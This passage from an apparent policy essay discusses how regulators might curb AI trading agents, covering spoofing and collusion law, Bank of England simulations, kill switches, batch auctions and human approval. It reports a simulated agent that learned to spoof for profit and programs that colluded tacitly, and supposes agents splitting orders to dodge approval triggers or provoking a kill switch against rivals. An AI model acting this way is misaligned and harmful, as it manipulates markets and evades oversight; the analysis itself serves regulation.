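Surveillance is meant to catch the manipulation that gets past these barriers. Regulators now have much better records than in 2010. The US Consolidated Audit Trail follows orders in shares and options across all the exchanges. In the EU, firms have to tell regulators which algorithm was behind a trade, information that academics complain they lack. An identifier doesn't show how the algorithm learned its strategy, though, and surveillance software works best on known patterns, while an agent might find new ones. Brunnermeier also expects AI to let regulators monitor markets at a scale and speed that no human examiner could match.

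Even a complete record of trades may not prove manipulation, because many of the relevant laws depend on what the trader meant to do. Market makers legitimately cancel most of their orders, so US law treats a cancelled order as spoofing only if the trader already meant to cancel it when placing it. A jury convicted Michael Coscia, who had placed fake sell orders, partly because his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act "like a decoy".

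A learning agent could spoof without anyone telling it to. The agent in Byrd's simulation learned to spoof because its only reward was profit. If an agent did the same in a real market, a court that searched its developer's emails might find only a request for a profitable trading program.

The law on collusion has a similar gap. US antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, but firms that merely notice and match each other's behaviour have usually not broken it. The programs that Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied restrained competition without exchanging messages.

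EU law arguably already handles much of this. The Market Abuse Regulation bans trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that fix a price at an artificial level. A regulator can impose civil penalties without proving intent. A trader has a defence if it shows legitimate reasons and follows a market practice that the regulator accepts, so part of the burden of proof already falls on the trader. The law also includes algorithmic strategies among its examples of manipulation. A firm can break the separate rules on testing and control even if nobody there intended manipulation. ESMA's February 2026 guidance advised supervisors on using this existing framework.

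The argument that existing safeguards would hold is stronger for manipulation than for collusion. Fake orders send a false signal, but two programs that each buy slightly less than they would if they were competing do not, and EU competition law also looks for some form of coordination. EU criminal penalties for market abuse still require intent. A regulator also has to show that a price was artificial, which means estimating what it would have been without the suspect trades. That can take a long time, as the dispute between Sebi and Jane Street suggests.

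Brunnermeier suggests going further by making traders liable for outcomes and shifting the burden of proof to them. Regulators would no longer have to establish what a program intended, but the rule would also catch honest traders. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 trading programs manipulate prices, and a test correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 90 manipulative programs and 99 innocent ones. Firms that had to prove their innocence every time might trade less, especially in volatile markets where their orders are most useful.

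### The Bank of England's work in 2026

British regulators have been moving from general warnings towards experiments. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee later accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She said the Bank was analysing AI scenarios and working with its international counterparts to build simulations of how AI agents might amplify a crisis by herding, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

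The simulations are part of a collaboration with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will put language models in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to study what makes the models' decisions more or less alike and to explore ways of changing the agents' behaviour. This should produce better evidence on herding than surveys can. It is less likely to reveal what one exceptional agent could do, because the researchers are studying how portfolio managers respond to information and constraints, not whether one can exploit the others.

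Breeden said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that the simulations could also help to explore possible protections. One is to include public policy aims in the goals that firms give their agents. Another is a control similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) led with the kill switch, but Breeden raised it as a question for research, not as a proposed rule. She also said that existing regulation was not built with autonomous agents in mind, which suggests she is less confident in it than those who think current law is enough.

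By November, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed two weeks later. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee judged that systemically important parts of finance still made only limited use of AI agents. But it warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, and it said that questions of liability and compensation remain open.

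That increase in authority could be gradual. Very few firms in the Bank's October survey gave agents broad autonomy, but 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern on 16 November when he warned about traders relying on a few models with overlapping training data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

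### What happens when someone switches the machines off

A firm's own kill switch could have saved Knight Capital a great deal of money. A switch for the whole market is riskier because other traders depend on the programs it would stop. Brunnermeier argues that a market-wide switch would interrupt hedges, trigger margin calls and remove much of the market's liquidity, since algorithms now do most of the market making.

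For example, a program might own £100 million of shares and offset the risk by shorting £100 million of index futures. If the switch stops it just after it has bought back the futures, it still owns the shares but without the hedge, and a 5% fall in the shares costs it £5 million. Thousands of programs could be in a similar position, and their lenders might demand more collateral while the programs were unable to trade.

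Stopping only the dangerous agents would do less damage, but the authorities would have to identify them within minutes. The crash might be over before they were sure, and acting on weak evidence could remove the traders who were buying. An agent that learned when officials tend to use the switch might try to provoke them into using it against its rivals.

Brunnermeier calls the kill switch an "illusion" if people can no longer trade without the machines. He compares relying on it to expecting cash to replace electronic payments during a shutdown. The comparison applies mainly to the future, and to a switch that stops all automated trading. While learning agents with real autonomy remain rare, a market could probably do without them for a day. That will get harder as their share of trading grows, so it makes sense to test the switch before markets depend on them.

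### Separate and slower markets

Brunnermeier would prefer to redesign markets before a crisis. He mainly proposes separate venues, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the machines malfunctioned, people could keep trading in the slow venue, and officials could temporarily let essential business move there. Having this fallback would make a kill switch more credible. People would also keep their trading skills, which could otherwise fade as they came to rely on AI.

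Brunnermeier accepts that this sacrifices efficiency in normal times. If a market's volume splits evenly between two venues, an order that was a tenth of the whole market's daily volume becomes a fifth of one venue's. With daily volatility of 2%, its price impact under the square-root law rises from 0.63% to 0.89%. Pension savers would pay that extra cost every day for protection they might rarely need.

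The boundary between the two venues would also be hard to enforce. Brunnermeier expects many traders to be part human and part machine, and an agent barred from the slow venue could tell a person what to order. Traders moving freely between the venues would keep prices close together, but they would also spread a crash from one to the other, as happened from futures to shares in 2010. Without that movement, the same share may have two quite different prices.

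Frequent batch auctions would slow trading without excluding anyone. In an ordinary order book, the exchange processes orders one at a time, so the fastest trader gets the deal. Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares at £10.01 when good news arrives. A fast program can buy them before the market maker cancels the offer. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, perhaps a second or less, and then makes all the possible trades at a single price. The market maker has time to cancel, and buyers have to compete by offering more.

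Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim made the best-known case for this design in 2015. They studied brief price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. As traders spent heavily on speed, the typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

Batch auctions delay everyone's trades. They also make it harder to trade in two markets at once, because the price in one may move after a trader has bought in the other. More importantly, they only remove an advantage in speed, and a superintelligent agent's main advantage would be in prediction. Small investors in Taiwan lost heavily during the 1990s even though the exchange matched orders in batches, once or twice every 90 seconds.

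Brunnermeier also recommends batch auctions against collusion, along with random clearing times and less detailed public data, because these would make it harder for programs to detect which of them had stopped colluding and punish it quickly. The experiments on learned collusion only partly support this. The programs started competing when their memory no longer included the last price. But each round of the simulated market was already a kind of batch auction, with one price for everyone, and they colluded anyway. Restricting information therefore seems to matter more than the auction. However, it would also leave honest traders knowing less, and they might offer worse prices as a result.

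His proposal to require variety among AI trading systems is meant to address both collusion and herding. The results of Ross and colleagues and of Kohli suggest that firms would need different risk rules as well as models from different companies. But forcing firms to differ would make some of them use methods they thought were worse, and several poor systems could be less safe than one good one.

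### Asking a person first

Regulators could also require a person to approve an agent's most important actions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, called in October for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

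People can't approve every order. Sarao's simple program changed its orders many thousands of times on the day of the flash crash, and Breeden thinks having a person involved in everything that agents do is unlikely to be realistic. If only large trades need approval, an agent can split them up, so the trigger for approval would have to account for the agent's total position and what it plans to do next.

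Brunnermeier points out that people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically, as the Citigroup trader did with 711 warnings. Fewer requests would allow more careful decisions but leave the agent unsupervised for longer. An approver can reliably catch an order that is far too big, but if the agent's plan is as hard to understand as AlphaGo's move 37 was at first, the approver will be legally responsible for a trade they can't judge.
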